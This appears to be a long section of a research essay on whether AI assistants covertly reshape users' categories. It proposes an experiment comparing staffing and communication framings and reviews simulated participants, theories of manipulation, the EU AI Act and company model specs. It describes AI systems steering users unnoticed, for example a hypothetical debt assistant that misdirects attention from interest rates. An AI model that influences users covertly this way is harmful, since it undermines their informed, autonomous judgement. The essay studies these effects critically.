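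Researchers also disagree about what recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation are. According to *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, Sprangers and Schwartz treated them as the reasons the meaning of an answer changes, whereas Vanier and colleagues treat them as descriptions of how response shift can occur. Under the second view, a researcher who finds recalibration still has to explain what caused it.

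Besides including a randomly assigned comparison group without the assistant, the researcher could ask everyone to rate a fictional team from the same written description in both surveys. The fictional team's handovers are no later the second time, so if managers with the assistant lower their rating of them more than the comparison group does, their standard has probably changed. Records of when real handovers took place would be a further check.

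The model also assumes that the concept causes the answers, as a fever causes both a headache and chills. Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, point out that questions can instead describe the concept's components, and propose a different procedure for that case. For example, bad communication may consist of late handovers, unclear updates and pointless meetings, rather than cause them. These problems then need not rise and fall together, and the loadings would be a poor guide to what managers mean by communication.

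Even where the model fits the concept, it requires much more data than most chatbot studies collect. Researchers must estimate a loading and an intercept for every question at every sitting, which usually takes hundreds of people. Jabrayilov and colleagues had 540 patients. Fan and Liu's 16 participants may have changed their idea of what it means to make sense of a difficult event, but they were far too few to test this.

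The estimates also describe groups, so they can miss changes that differ between people. If the assistant made half of the managers stricter about handovers and the other half more lenient by the same amount, the average intercept would stay the same. Sorting tasks can detect such individual changes.

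## What the methods have in common, and an evaluation that combines them

To find out whether the assistant has changed the manager's categories, a researcher would have her talk to it for several weeks and, some time later, sort new cases without it. None of the studies described so far did all of this. The table compares nine of them, one for each method.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Exposures | Delay before last test | AI present at test | Main weakness |
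|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates (Jiang and colleagues) | Stated opinion | Reading one opposing statement | 1 debate | None | No | No measure of categories |
| Picture game (Yakura and colleagues) | Word choice | The other synonym | 12 rounds | 3 minutes | No | Priming could last that long |
| Podcasts (Yakura and colleagues) | Word frequency | Weighted average of other words | Unknown | Unknown | No, but available in daily life | Speakers' own AI use unknown |
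| LEGO pieces (Markman and Makin) | Free sorting | Building without talking, or not building | 1 to 3 models | None | No AI in study | Human partners only |
| Vaccine quotes (Schroeder and colleagues) | Labels | No suggestions | About 17 quotes | None | Yes | Copying looks the same as learning |
| Tissue images (Vicente and Matute) | Category boundary | Labelling alone | 60 images | None | No | No conversation and no delay |
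| Crime metaphors (Thibodeau and Boroditsky) | Proposed remedy | The other metaphor | 1 report | None | No AI in study | Little or no effect when people chose from a list |
| Television news (Iyengar and colleagues) | Importance of issues | Newscasts without the stories | 4 newscasts | 1 day | No AI in study | Small groups, assigned by viewing session |
| Advice on dilemmas (Rahman and colleagues) | Weight of values | Reading a fixed AI text | 1 conversation | About 6 minutes | No | Fading and failure to transfer look the same |

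In the experiments with an AI, the last test came within about six minutes. Only the television experiment had a one-day delay before the test. The LEGO experiment was the only one in which people sorted freely, and they did so after talking to another person. Some other chatbot studies had people repeat ratings weeks later, but the ratings were of opinions or moral judgements.

Without the AI, most of the effects on word choice and on tissue images remained, but the shift in values almost disappeared. The later pictures and tissue images resembled the earlier ones, but the last dilemma was a different problem, so a new evaluation should test people on both old and new cases.

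The comparison conditions also matter, since people who chat with an AI may differ afterwards from people who read a text just because chatting takes more time and effort. In the picture game and the crime experiments, both groups did the same task and only the words differed, so the words must have caused any difference between the groups. Researchers can test categories the same way if they can find two accurate descriptions of one problem.

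### Two accurate assistants

Suppose a project was ten days late. Two engineers were on leave when another team handed over its part, and nobody had told that team they would be away. One assistant could write that the project was two engineers short when the work arrived, and another that nobody had told the other team about the absences. Both descriptions are true, but the first suggests a staffing problem and the second a communication problem.

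An evaluation could randomly assign managers to four groups. All of them would review the same late projects once a week for four weeks:

- The first group discusses the projects with an assistant that describes them in terms of staffing.
- The second group discusses them with an assistant that describes them in terms of communication.
- The third group reads the messages that one of the assistants sent to someone in the first two groups. Half read about staffing and half about communication.
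- The fourth group reviews the projects without an assistant or its messages.

Experienced managers who don't know the study's purpose would first rate the accuracy of both descriptions of each project, and the researchers would drop any project whose two descriptions are rated differently. Neither assistant would recommend a remedy, because the study is meant to measure the effect of a description rather than of advice.

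The main comparison is between the first two groups. Both talk to an AI about the same projects for the same length of time, so a later difference in how they sort projects must come from how the assistants described them. The readers help show whether conversation matters, because they get the same considerations as the people who chatted, unlike the readers in the study by Rahman and colleagues. The fourth group shows how managers sort after four weeks of reviewing late projects on their own. Everyone sees the same projects, so a difference between the groups cannot be due to a change in how common handover failures are.

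### Tests after a day and after a month

Everyone would take the same kinds of test before the first session, one day after the last session and one month after it. There would be no AI in any of the tests. Most of the projects would be new each time, and the researchers would vary which set came first. The tests would come in this order:

| Test | What the manager does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
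| Open list | Lists what she would want to know about any late project | Salience |
| Spoken description | Explains three late projects to a colleague who is not in the study | Vocabulary, and separately the cause and remedy she names |
| Free sorting | Groups 12 projects by what went wrong | Categories |
| Opinion items | Answers questions such as "Do you support hiring more staff?" | Stated opinion |

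The opinion items come last because they mention hiring, which could affect the other answers.

Two of the 12 projects in the sorting test would have a single cause of delay, a vacancy in one and a late handover in the other. The remaining ten would have both causes. A mixed project would count as a communication problem if the manager put it in the same pile as the late-handover project and put the vacancy project in a different pile. She wouldn't have to name the piles, so picking up the phrase "communication problem" would not by itself raise her score. The researchers would need a pilot study to check that most managers put the two single-cause projects in separate piles.

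### Blind coding and a hidden purpose

The lists and spoken descriptions need coders, who should not know which group a manager was in. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect people's ratings of language models, illustrates why. The study's classifier had no information about which group a participant belonged to, so its errors were spread equally across the groups. Such errors make a difference between groups look smaller but do not create one.

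Coding errors can greatly increase the number of people a study needs. Suppose 60% of descriptions in one group and 50% in another really treat the delay as a communication problem, and coders misclassify 10% of the descriptions that do and 10% of those that don't. On average, they will count 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% in the first group and 50% in the second. Detecting a difference of 8 points instead of 10 takes about 605 people per group instead of 385.

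A coder may also classify a manager's answer by a phrase the manager picked up from the assistant instead of by the cause the manager names. Replacing both assistants' key phrases with a neutral word before coding would help prevent this. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, recommend checking how coding errors affect the difference between groups, since coders can agree well overall and still make errors that distort that difference.

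Managers who guess the study's purpose may sort as they think the researcher wants, or deliberately resist. Rahman and colleagues told participants that their study was about giving advice and assessing language models. Afterwards they disclosed that it was about changes in values and let people withdraw their data. Researchers could similarly tell the managers that the study is about reviewing projects with and without AI. After the last test, they could ask an open question about what the managers thought the study was for, to see how many had guessed.

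### How many managers

Suppose that after a month, managers who had the communication assistant treat 60% of mixed projects as communication problems, and those who had the staffing assistant treat 50% that way. If each manager judges one project, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

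n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

A 10-point difference here is a small effect, with a d of about 0.2. Yakura and colleagues planned their picture game to detect a d of 0.3.

Comparing two assistants with each other greatly reduces the number of people the study needs. If each moves managers by 5 points in its own direction, the shares are 55% and 45%, and about 390 people per group are still enough. Detecting the 5-point difference between either assistant's group and the managers without AI would take about 1,560 people per group. The study could therefore show that the assistants' descriptions matter, but not which assistant had the greater effect. With about 190 people reading each kind of message, it could also reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more between the groups of readers.

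Many people will drop out. Just under a third of Talk2AI's initial participants completed all four weekly sessions. At that rate, getting 385 finishers per group would require inviting about 1,200 people to each, or 4,800 in all. Even this may be too few, because this evaluation adds a test a month later, which Talk2AI did not have.

Dropout can also bias the result. If managers with large teams find the communication assistant useless and leave, the groups will no longer be comparable. The researchers should assign people to groups only after the first test, so that people who never start don't unbalance them. They should also compare the first test results of those who left and those who stayed, and pay more for the final session than for the earlier ones.

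### Several projects per person

Asking each manager about more projects reduces the number of managers needed, but ten answers from one person are less informative than one answer each from ten people. If m is the number of projects per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, then:

people per group = 385 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

| Projects per person | People per group if ρ = 0.2 | People per group if ρ = 0.4 | Invitations per group if ρ = 0.4 |
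|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 139 | 200 | 630 |
| 10 | 108 | 177 | 550 |
| 20 | 92 | 166 | 520 |

Carrillo and colleagues' statistical models of the Talk2AI ratings imply correlations of about 0.37 to 0.54 between one person's answers in different weeks. Participants were answering the same question each time, so these correlations are only a rough guide to how consistently a manager judges ten different projects. If ρ is about 0.4, having each manager judge ten projects instead of one would more than halve the number of managers needed, but adding another ten projects would reduce it only slightly further.

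Using more projects also makes the result less dependent on the details of any one. If everyone judged only the project with the two absent engineers, a shift in their judgments might mean only that the assistants had changed how people think about holidays.

### One primary outcome

Four tests, two dates and three comparisons between groups make 24 possible results. If the assistants had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The researchers should therefore name one primary outcome before they collect data. The best choice is the difference between the two assistant groups in the share of new mixed projects that managers sort as communication problems after a month. Measuring it requires no coders, and ordinary priming would not last that long.

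For the other results, the researchers could use the Holm correction, as Rahman and colleagues did. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. For three results, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. If the p-values after a month were 0.004 for vocabulary, 0.03 for the open list and 0.40 for the opinion items, only the effect on vocabulary would count as significant. The effect on the open list would be significant without the correction, but 0.03 is above its limit of 0.025.

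To support the claim that categories changed and opinions did not, the researchers need an equivalence test for opinions. A p-value of 0.40 would not be enough, since the study might have been too small to detect a change. For the equivalence test, the researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, for example 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. They can call the groups equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits.

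If opinions really are the same, a study with 385 people per group has about a 74% chance of passing this test. With 177 per group, the chance falls to about 19%. Ten projects per person would therefore be enough for the sorting test but would leave the opinion question unresolved. Researchers who want to compare the two would need the larger sample, or enough opinion questions to make each person's score more precise.

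### Published evaluations with other outcomes

Some published evaluations already have parts of this design. *DeliberationBench* compares how people's attitudes change after discussing policy with a language model to how they changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens learned about an issue and then discussed it. Its comparison group chats with the AI about travel. This group is useful because half of the benchmark's 12 topics concern AI chatbots, and talking to one about anything could change people's views of them. But the benchmark measures attitudes towards proposals, so it would not detect a change in what kind of problem people think an issue is.

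AI companies can also study use on a much larger scale. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) accompanies the 28-day trial with 981 people and adds a survey of over 4,000 users, three months of usage data from about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, and automated classification of more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The study covered emotional use and well-being, but similar classifiers could record whether the assistant or the user was the first to describe a problem as one of communication.

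### Years of use, chosen topics and a shared model

Four weeks is short compared with ordinary use. Four sessions of ten exchanges give each participant 40 exchanges, while the 300 people whose ChatGPT logs Karnam and colleagues collected had about 2,750 each. An effect that builds up over years could be too small to detect after a month, or people could get used to an assistant's phrases and stop noticing them. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) lists long-term cognitive effects as an open question and notes a lack of studies tracking changes in abstraction, memory and reasoning strategies over time.

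The researchers would also choose the topic. Outside the study, a manager might never ask an assistant about delays, or might ask only when she already suspects a communication problem. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between trials and logs of ordinary use. Trials can isolate causes, but people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently. Logs avoid much of this problem but can't establish what caused a change. A company could combine some advantages of both by randomly assigning each manager one of the two assistants for everyday work. The managers would then choose their own topics, although the assistant might affect which ones they chose.

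A third limitation is that each participant would return to colleagues who had not used the same assistant. Those colleagues might challenge the phrase "communication problem" or ask what the participant meant by it. If the whole office used that assistant, colleagues might repeat the phrase. To study this, researchers would have to assign whole companies to each assistant. If 20 managers took part in each company and the correlation between colleagues' answers was 0.05, the required number of managers would rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. With one project per person, the study would need about 750 managers in 38 companies for each assistant. Even this study could not show what happens when nearly everyone in a country uses the same model, because there would be no comparison group.

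### Simulated managers

The evidence suggests that having a language model play the 4,800 managers would be unreliable for most of the outcomes in this evaluation. A simulation would, however, avoid the expense of inviting real managers, and it could run in an afternoon without exposing anyone to a harmful assistant.

Simulated managers might adopt the assistant's vocabulary too readily. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more likely each side of a real ChatGPT conversation was to use a common noun if the other side had just used it. The increase averaged 14 percentage points for users and 44 for ChatGPT. A model instructed to play a user might behave differently from one acting as an assistant, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative,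 too uniform in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration.

Shared words would also be harder to interpret with simulated users. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents described abstract shapes to each other. Partners' labels overlapped almost completely, but so did the labels of agents from different pairs, who had never interacted. By contrast, human partners' labels overlapped more than those of people from different pairs, and the gap grew over time. If a simulated manager writes "communication problem", she might have used the phrase without the assistant.

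Simulations of how people change their minds have their own errors. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had six models predict how 391 people in the United Kingdom would change their views after reading online comments. Five of the models were not systematically biased in either direction when given people's real starting opinions, but all six failed without them. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. A simulation of the managers would therefore probably need their real starting categories, and researchers would have to recruit managers to learn them.

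The models' judgments about what is convincing also differ from people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on a forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. The models judged whether each reply would change the person's view, and their judgments agreed only slightly with the real outcomes (Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18). They agreed with each other much more than with people. Running the simulation on several models would therefore be a poor check on its accuracy.

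A more serious problem is that simulations may link opinions and categories more closely than people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and environmental action were weakly correlated (r = 0.11). In the simulated data, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. If models exaggerate the link between opinions and sorting in the same way, a simulation could miss a change in categories that leaves opinions the same.

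Li and Ji also found that realistic answers do not guarantee accurate estimates of an intervention's effects. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regression methods did, but their errors in estimating the effects of the interventions were about twice as large. Supplying examples from similar respondents improved the predictions of individual answers but made most of the effect estimates less accurate.

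Matching a known human result is also weaker evidence than it seems when the human effect is small. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 came close enough to the human effect to pass an equivalence test in 58 comparisons, but in 42 of them (72%), a prediction of no effect would have passed too. In the other 16, a prediction of no effect would have failed. A model that did not respond to the interventions would be expected to produce only 1.6 such passes, so GPT-4 did have some predictive ability. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched people's intentions on three of four targets in simulations of two experiments on social norms, but its simulated participants changed their beliefs about those norms by only 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people.

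Researchers can't simply correct for such errors, because they go in both directions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how models tend to overestimate effects, while Sonnet 5.5 greatly underestimated this one. A simulation would also be a poor guide to how many managers to recruit. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), simulated users tended to resemble a positive average person and lacked much of the variation between individuals, which determines ρ in the calculation above.

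The month between the last session and the final test is especially hard to simulate. A manager gradually forgets some of the earlier conversations and discusses the rest with colleagues, whereas a model either has them in its input or doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulations become less realistic as they cover longer periods.

Simulated managers could still help prepare the study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve the design of an experiment before real people take part. Here, they could reveal that an instruction is ambiguous, that one assistant keeps recommending remedies, or that a project meant to be mixed looks like a plain vacancy. A pilot with a few dozen managers would then show whether the same problems occur with real people.

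## When is a change in someone's categories undue influence?

If the evaluation finds that managers who used the communication assistant still sort late projects its way a month later, that alone doesn't mean anyone has wronged them. Medical schools are meant to change how students group symptoms, and people may be grateful to a friend who points out that what they call laziness looks more like depression. Influence is undue if it is objectionable because of how it works, where it leads or who controls it, but there is no agreed test for this. Possible tests include whether the influence was hidden, whether the person would endorse it on reflection, whether the new category is accurate and useful, and whether a few companies are shaping the categories of too many people. Each gives a doubtful answer in some cases.

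### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by examining their own decision. This distinguishes manipulation from arguments and threats, which people usually notice and can take into account.

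Susser and colleagues consider even benevolent manipulation harmful. A person whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappeared would be pleased, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Manipulation damages the decision-making process, so a good result doesn't remove the harm, although it can sometimes outweigh it.

Much of an AI's influence on words and categories is probably hidden in this sense. Only 3% of players in the picture game noticed the chatbot's unusual word choices. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop paying attention to a technology once they are used to it, so a manager who opens her assistant every morning will think about her projects rather than how it describes them.

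However, people absorb most of their categories without noticing. Children learn where blue ends and green begins, and new employees learn which complaints count as urgent. The definition excludes such cases because nobody is deliberately exploiting a weakness. But in the study of advice on dilemmas, people's values shifted after they talked with chatbots that had instructions not to advocate any. If nobody planned a shift like that, the definition excludes it too, however large or harmful it is. Because the definition requires intent, a company could even avoid a charge of manipulation by never investigating how its assistant affects users' categories.

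Open influence can also be objectionable. An employer could announce that staff must call every complaint about workload a "time management issue" and enforce the rule in every form and meeting. The employees would know what was happening, but after a year they might still find it harder to think of overwork as the employer's responsibility.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Researchers therefore have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. In the evaluation of managers, they could tell half the managers how the assistant had been describing the projects, then have everyone sort new ones. If the informed managers returned to their old groupings, they could still control the category once they knew where it came from. If they kept the new groupings, they might be unable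 to give them up or might prefer them, so the researchers would also have to ask them why.

### Changing concepts for people's own good

In philosophy, conceptual engineering means evaluating concepts and trying to improve them. For example, some philosophers want to eliminate ethnic slurs because a slur makes it easy to infer from someone's nationality that the person is cruel. Kitsik, in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering* (2022), argues that changing people's concepts in this way can violate their sovereignty over their own beliefs, even if the change improves their thinking.

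Kitsik's objection applies when well-meaning people use assumptions about how minds work to shape others' beliefs without consulting them, in a way that those others could reasonably find intrusive. She thinks it is reasonable to object to significant control of this kind if the people exerting it could have explained and argued instead, even if that would have been slower and less effective. In one of her examples, a doctor who wants a patient to agree to an operation says that the chance of survival is 99%, rather than that the chance of dying is 1%. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that such framing does give the patient a reason, because it implies that the doctor recommends the operation. Kitsik replies that the doctor could have recommended it openly, which would have left the patient more control. Her objection therefore doesn't depend on the influence bypassing reason.

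Philosophers have proposed that one way to change a concept is to talk as if the word already had its new meaning. An assistant does something similar when it calls the delay a "communication problem" without comment. It could instead suggest that the delay might also be a communication problem, explain why, and ask whether that fits, so that the manager could reject the label. Developers could randomly assign users to the two styles and measure whether the explicit suggestion changes their categories less.

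Kitsik thinks the violation of sovereignty counts against such projects, but that other reasons can outweigh it. She compares two imagined campaigns. One uses published arguments and social pressure to discourage people from using rape as a metaphor for a sporting defeat. She finds this plausibly justified, because the metaphor supports false beliefs that harm victims, and arguments alone would change few minds. The other campaign redefines "man" and "woman" to refer to social advantage and disadvantage, and its supporters lobby institutions and dismiss objections as backlash. Kitsik finds this harder to justify, partly because it directs attention to one of several important concerns. An assistant that always describes delays as communication problems is more like the second campaign, because it directs attention to communication when staffing matters too.

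A defender of conceptual engineering could say that something will shape people's concepts anyway, so it is better for people with good intentions to do it than to leave it to chance or to people with bad ones. Kitsik answers that engineers can also make people aware of how concepts direct their attention, and offer alternatives with reasons. This is harder for an assistant, which can't describe a late project without using some category. Discussing the alternatives in every sentence would make its answers unreadable, but it could limit this to cases where the choice of category affects what the user does next, such as when the manager is deciding whether to hire.

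### Endorsement on reflection

If the manager learned exactly how the assistant had changed her categories and still approved, it would be hard to complain on her behalf. Susser and colleagues also treat endorsement as part of autonomy, saying that autonomous people act for reasons they recognise and endorse as their own, or would endorse on reflection.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes research on conversations that could lead users to beliefs at odds with reality or actions at odds with their own values. Users rated these conversations more highly than ordinary helpful ones, so a high rating for the manager's assistant would be poor evidence that she would endorse its influence if she understood it.

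Informed reflection has its own problem, because the manager has to reflect with the categories she has now. If she thinks of delays as communication problems, she will probably judge the assistant by whether communication has improved. She might have judged it by different standards three months earlier, and it isn't obvious which judgement should count. Asking for her approval in advance doesn't solve this, since people can't properly evaluate a concept they haven't learned.

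An experiment could at least show how much managers' endorsement of a grouping depends on which assistant they used. After the final sorting test, the researchers would explain both assistants to all the managers, show them both descriptions of each project, and ask which grouping they want to keep. The table shows two invented results.

| | Staffing assistant's users who choose the communication grouping | Communication assistant's users who choose it |
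|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Result 2 | 70% | 70% |

In the first result, 80% of each group endorse the grouping they were randomly assigned. A study of only one assistant would have found 80% approval, but that approval is weak evidence of the grouping's merits. In the second, people reach the same preference from different starting points, so their endorsement is better evidence, though still not conclusive, because both groups may share a bias that neither assistant caused.

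### Accuracy and usefulness

As students learn physics, they may stop grouping problems by objects such as springs and slopes and start grouping them by the principles that solve them. Few people would call this undue influence, even if a student never noticed the change. Simion, a philosopher, argues that people should improve a concept only insofar as doing so causes no epistemic loss, such as a loss of knowledge. On this view, a category that comforts users but hides relevant facts would not be an improvement.

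But an accurate result doesn't excuse every method. Kitsik discusses an example from Emma Bullock, in which someone secretly plays lectures on quantum mechanics to a sleeping person. Even if the sleeper woke up knowing more physics, they would have good reason to object.

It is also often unclear which category is more accurate. "Staffing problem" and "communication problem" both fit the project with the two absent engineers. Which is more useful depends on whether the manager can hire people or only change how teams talk to each other. An assistant may also influence her goals, and its new category could then be useful mainly for goals she got from the assistant. Kitsik cites a similar point by Robert Mark Simpson, who argues that the aims of an inquiry change as it develops, so it's hard to tell what would help without consulting the inquirer.

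Researchers could test a category's usefulness by asking managers which remedy would prevent the next delay, then assigning remedies to projects at random and checking what happens. The assignment would have to be random because managers who stop hiring don't find out whether hiring would have helped. Few companies would allow this for expensive decisions such as hiring.

### Harmless shifts that add up

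An influence can be open, endorsed and accurate for every user and still have a bad effect overall. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, an opinion article from 2026, accepts that language models can help individuals communicate and create, but argues that their widespread use could make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike.

One of its examples is about Menominee children, who are Native American and often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological type. Both groupings are correct. If all these children learned from an assistant that used only biological types, none would learn anything false, but the Menominee children might lose a way of seeing how species depend on each other.

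The article also cites research in which groups of people who reason differently outperformed groups of the most able individuals. For example, suppose poor communication delayed 70 of 100 late projects and vacancies delayed the other 30. One manager always suspects communication first, and her colleague always suspects vacancies. Then both start using an assistant that points to communication.

| | Before | After |
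|---|---|---|
| Projects the first manager gets right | 70 | 70 |
| Projects her colleague gets right | 30 | 70 |
| Average per manager | 50 | 70 |
| Projects at least one of them gets right | 100 | 70 |

Neither manager has become worse at her job, and one has become much better. But for 30 projects, neither now suspects the real cause. A study that scored the managers separately would have reported only the improvement.

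Shared categories also have benefits. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to mean the same thing by "emergency", and the two managers in the example would have had to settle their disagreement before they could act. The article recognises that diversity makes coordination harder. National curricula and standard textbooks also give millions of people the same categories, often for good reasons. Convergence alone therefore doesn't make an influence undue. It matters whether people still have access to alternatives and who decides which category becomes standard. The article warns that a few powerful companies control the most widely used models and could shape perspectives for their own benefit. A company can also change a model's descriptions for all its users overnight, whereas teachers can read a new edition of a textbook before they use it.

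The article's evidence is mostly about texts, opinions and ideas. To test whether categories are converging, researchers would have to check whether people who start using the same model come to sort cases more similarly than a comparison group does.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard, and many people consider these polls a fair way to influence opinion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens completes one survey before deliberating and another afterwards. In between, they read balanced material, discuss policy proposals in small groups and question competing experts. *DeliberationBench* argues that people who change their minds this way do so mainly because of reasons they recognise and endorse.

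The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics including taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how AI chatbots should behave. In the new experiment, about three quarters of participants discussed one group of proposals with one of six models, for ten minutes on average. The others talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

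After the policy conversations, answers had moved in either direction by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the political proposals and 1.30 points for those about chatbots, though part of this is ordinary inconsistency. The researchers then compared each proposal's average change after the conversations with its average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion even though participants rated some of them as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, which is another reason not to judge influence by users' ratings.

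Disagreement fell in the deliberative polls but not after the AI conversations. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13. After the conversations, it rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the others, although the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the conversations. The paper suggests that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but the experiment did not test this.

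The paper calls its standard procedural, because people can accept it without agreeing on which opinions are right. But the benchmark compares only the results of the two processes. A chatbot that lied to its users could do well on it if the lies moved them in the same direction as a fair discussion would. The paper acknowledges that similar results can come from different mechanisms, and advises against training models to match the polls. A model could also differ from the polls because it has better information. The paper therefore recommends investigating large differences one by one. It describes those that benefit the model's maker as especially concerning.

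Researchers could build a similar standard for categories. A random sample of managers would sort 20 late projects into groups, read a balanced briefing, discuss the projects in small groups, question experts who favour different explanations, and sort the projects again. For each pair of projects, the researchers would measure the change in the share of managers who group the two together, and compare it with the change among users of an assistant.

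Researchers would have to compare how far deliberation and the assistant each move people, as well as in which direction. Suppose 40% of managers group two projects together at first, 50% do so after fair deliberation, and 90% do so after using the assistant. Both processes moved people the same way, but the assistant nearly eliminated a disagreement that remained after deliberation.

Deliberation is also a less neutral standard for categories than for opinions. Someone has to write the briefing, and almost any description of a late project suggests what kind of problem it is. People who work together may start to sort things alike just because they need common terms, as the builders in the LEGO experiments may have done. A good discussion might end with two reasonable groupings, and averaging them would produce a grouping that no participant holds.

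In *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, Kitsik considers participatory conceptual engineering, in which many people improve shared concepts through rational discussion. Such discussions could produce a range of acceptable groupings instead of an average. An assistant's influence would then be a concern if it moved users outside that range or moved nearly all of them to the same point within it.

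### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), a practice is prohibited only if it meets all four of these conditions:

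1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

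A conceptual shift alone can't meet the last two conditions. The article requires a decision and a resulting harm, although the guidelines say that impaired decision-making can involve the formation of opinions and beliefs. If the manager sorts delays differently but acts as she did before, the ban doesn't apply. If she cancels a job advertisement because of the new category, she has made a decision, but the assistant may only have persuaded her, which is lawful. Another late project probably wouldn't count as significant harm either, since the guidelines describe such harm in terms of health and financial or economic interests.

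A shift in categories could still be one step in a violation. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. Suppose an assistant for people in debt always describes expensive loans as "budgeting tools" and diverts attention from the interest rate. Users might stop thinking of the loans as debt, take out several and lose their savings. The company need not have intended the harm, but the guidelines exclude incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

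The ban is poorly suited to homogenisation. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected and the duration of the harm are relevant to its significance, but the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Millions of individually harmless shifts would therefore fall outside the ban, even if together they made society worse off.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models

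OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models not to pursue their own agendas by steering users, and listed selective emphasis as one form of steering. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for models to follow a chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result.

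In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

People can disagree about whether an assistant should question a user's categories. Suppose a manager sees her delayed projects as a "staffing problem" and asks for help with a job advertisement. Her request most clearly signals that she wants the advertisement, but an assistant that simply writes it leaves her category unchallenged. If the assistant first asks whether late handovers might be causing the delays, it may serve her deeper aim of finishing projects on time, but it also introduces a category she didn't ask for.

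In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than an individual doing the same. Anthropic also treats an influence as a warning sign if the user would probably be upset to learn of it, which combines the tests of whether the influence is hidden and whether the user would endorse it.

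Both companies support human agency, but OpenAI puts more weight on what users want, and Anthropic on how users reach their conclusions. Rules against pursuing an agenda or promoting views are easier to apply to deliberate steering than to a model that uses the same category in every reply without promoting a view about the manager's staffing. To check whether a model follows the spirit of these documents, researchers could count how often it offers a second description of a problem when experienced managers think two descriptions fit equally well.

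### Three cases

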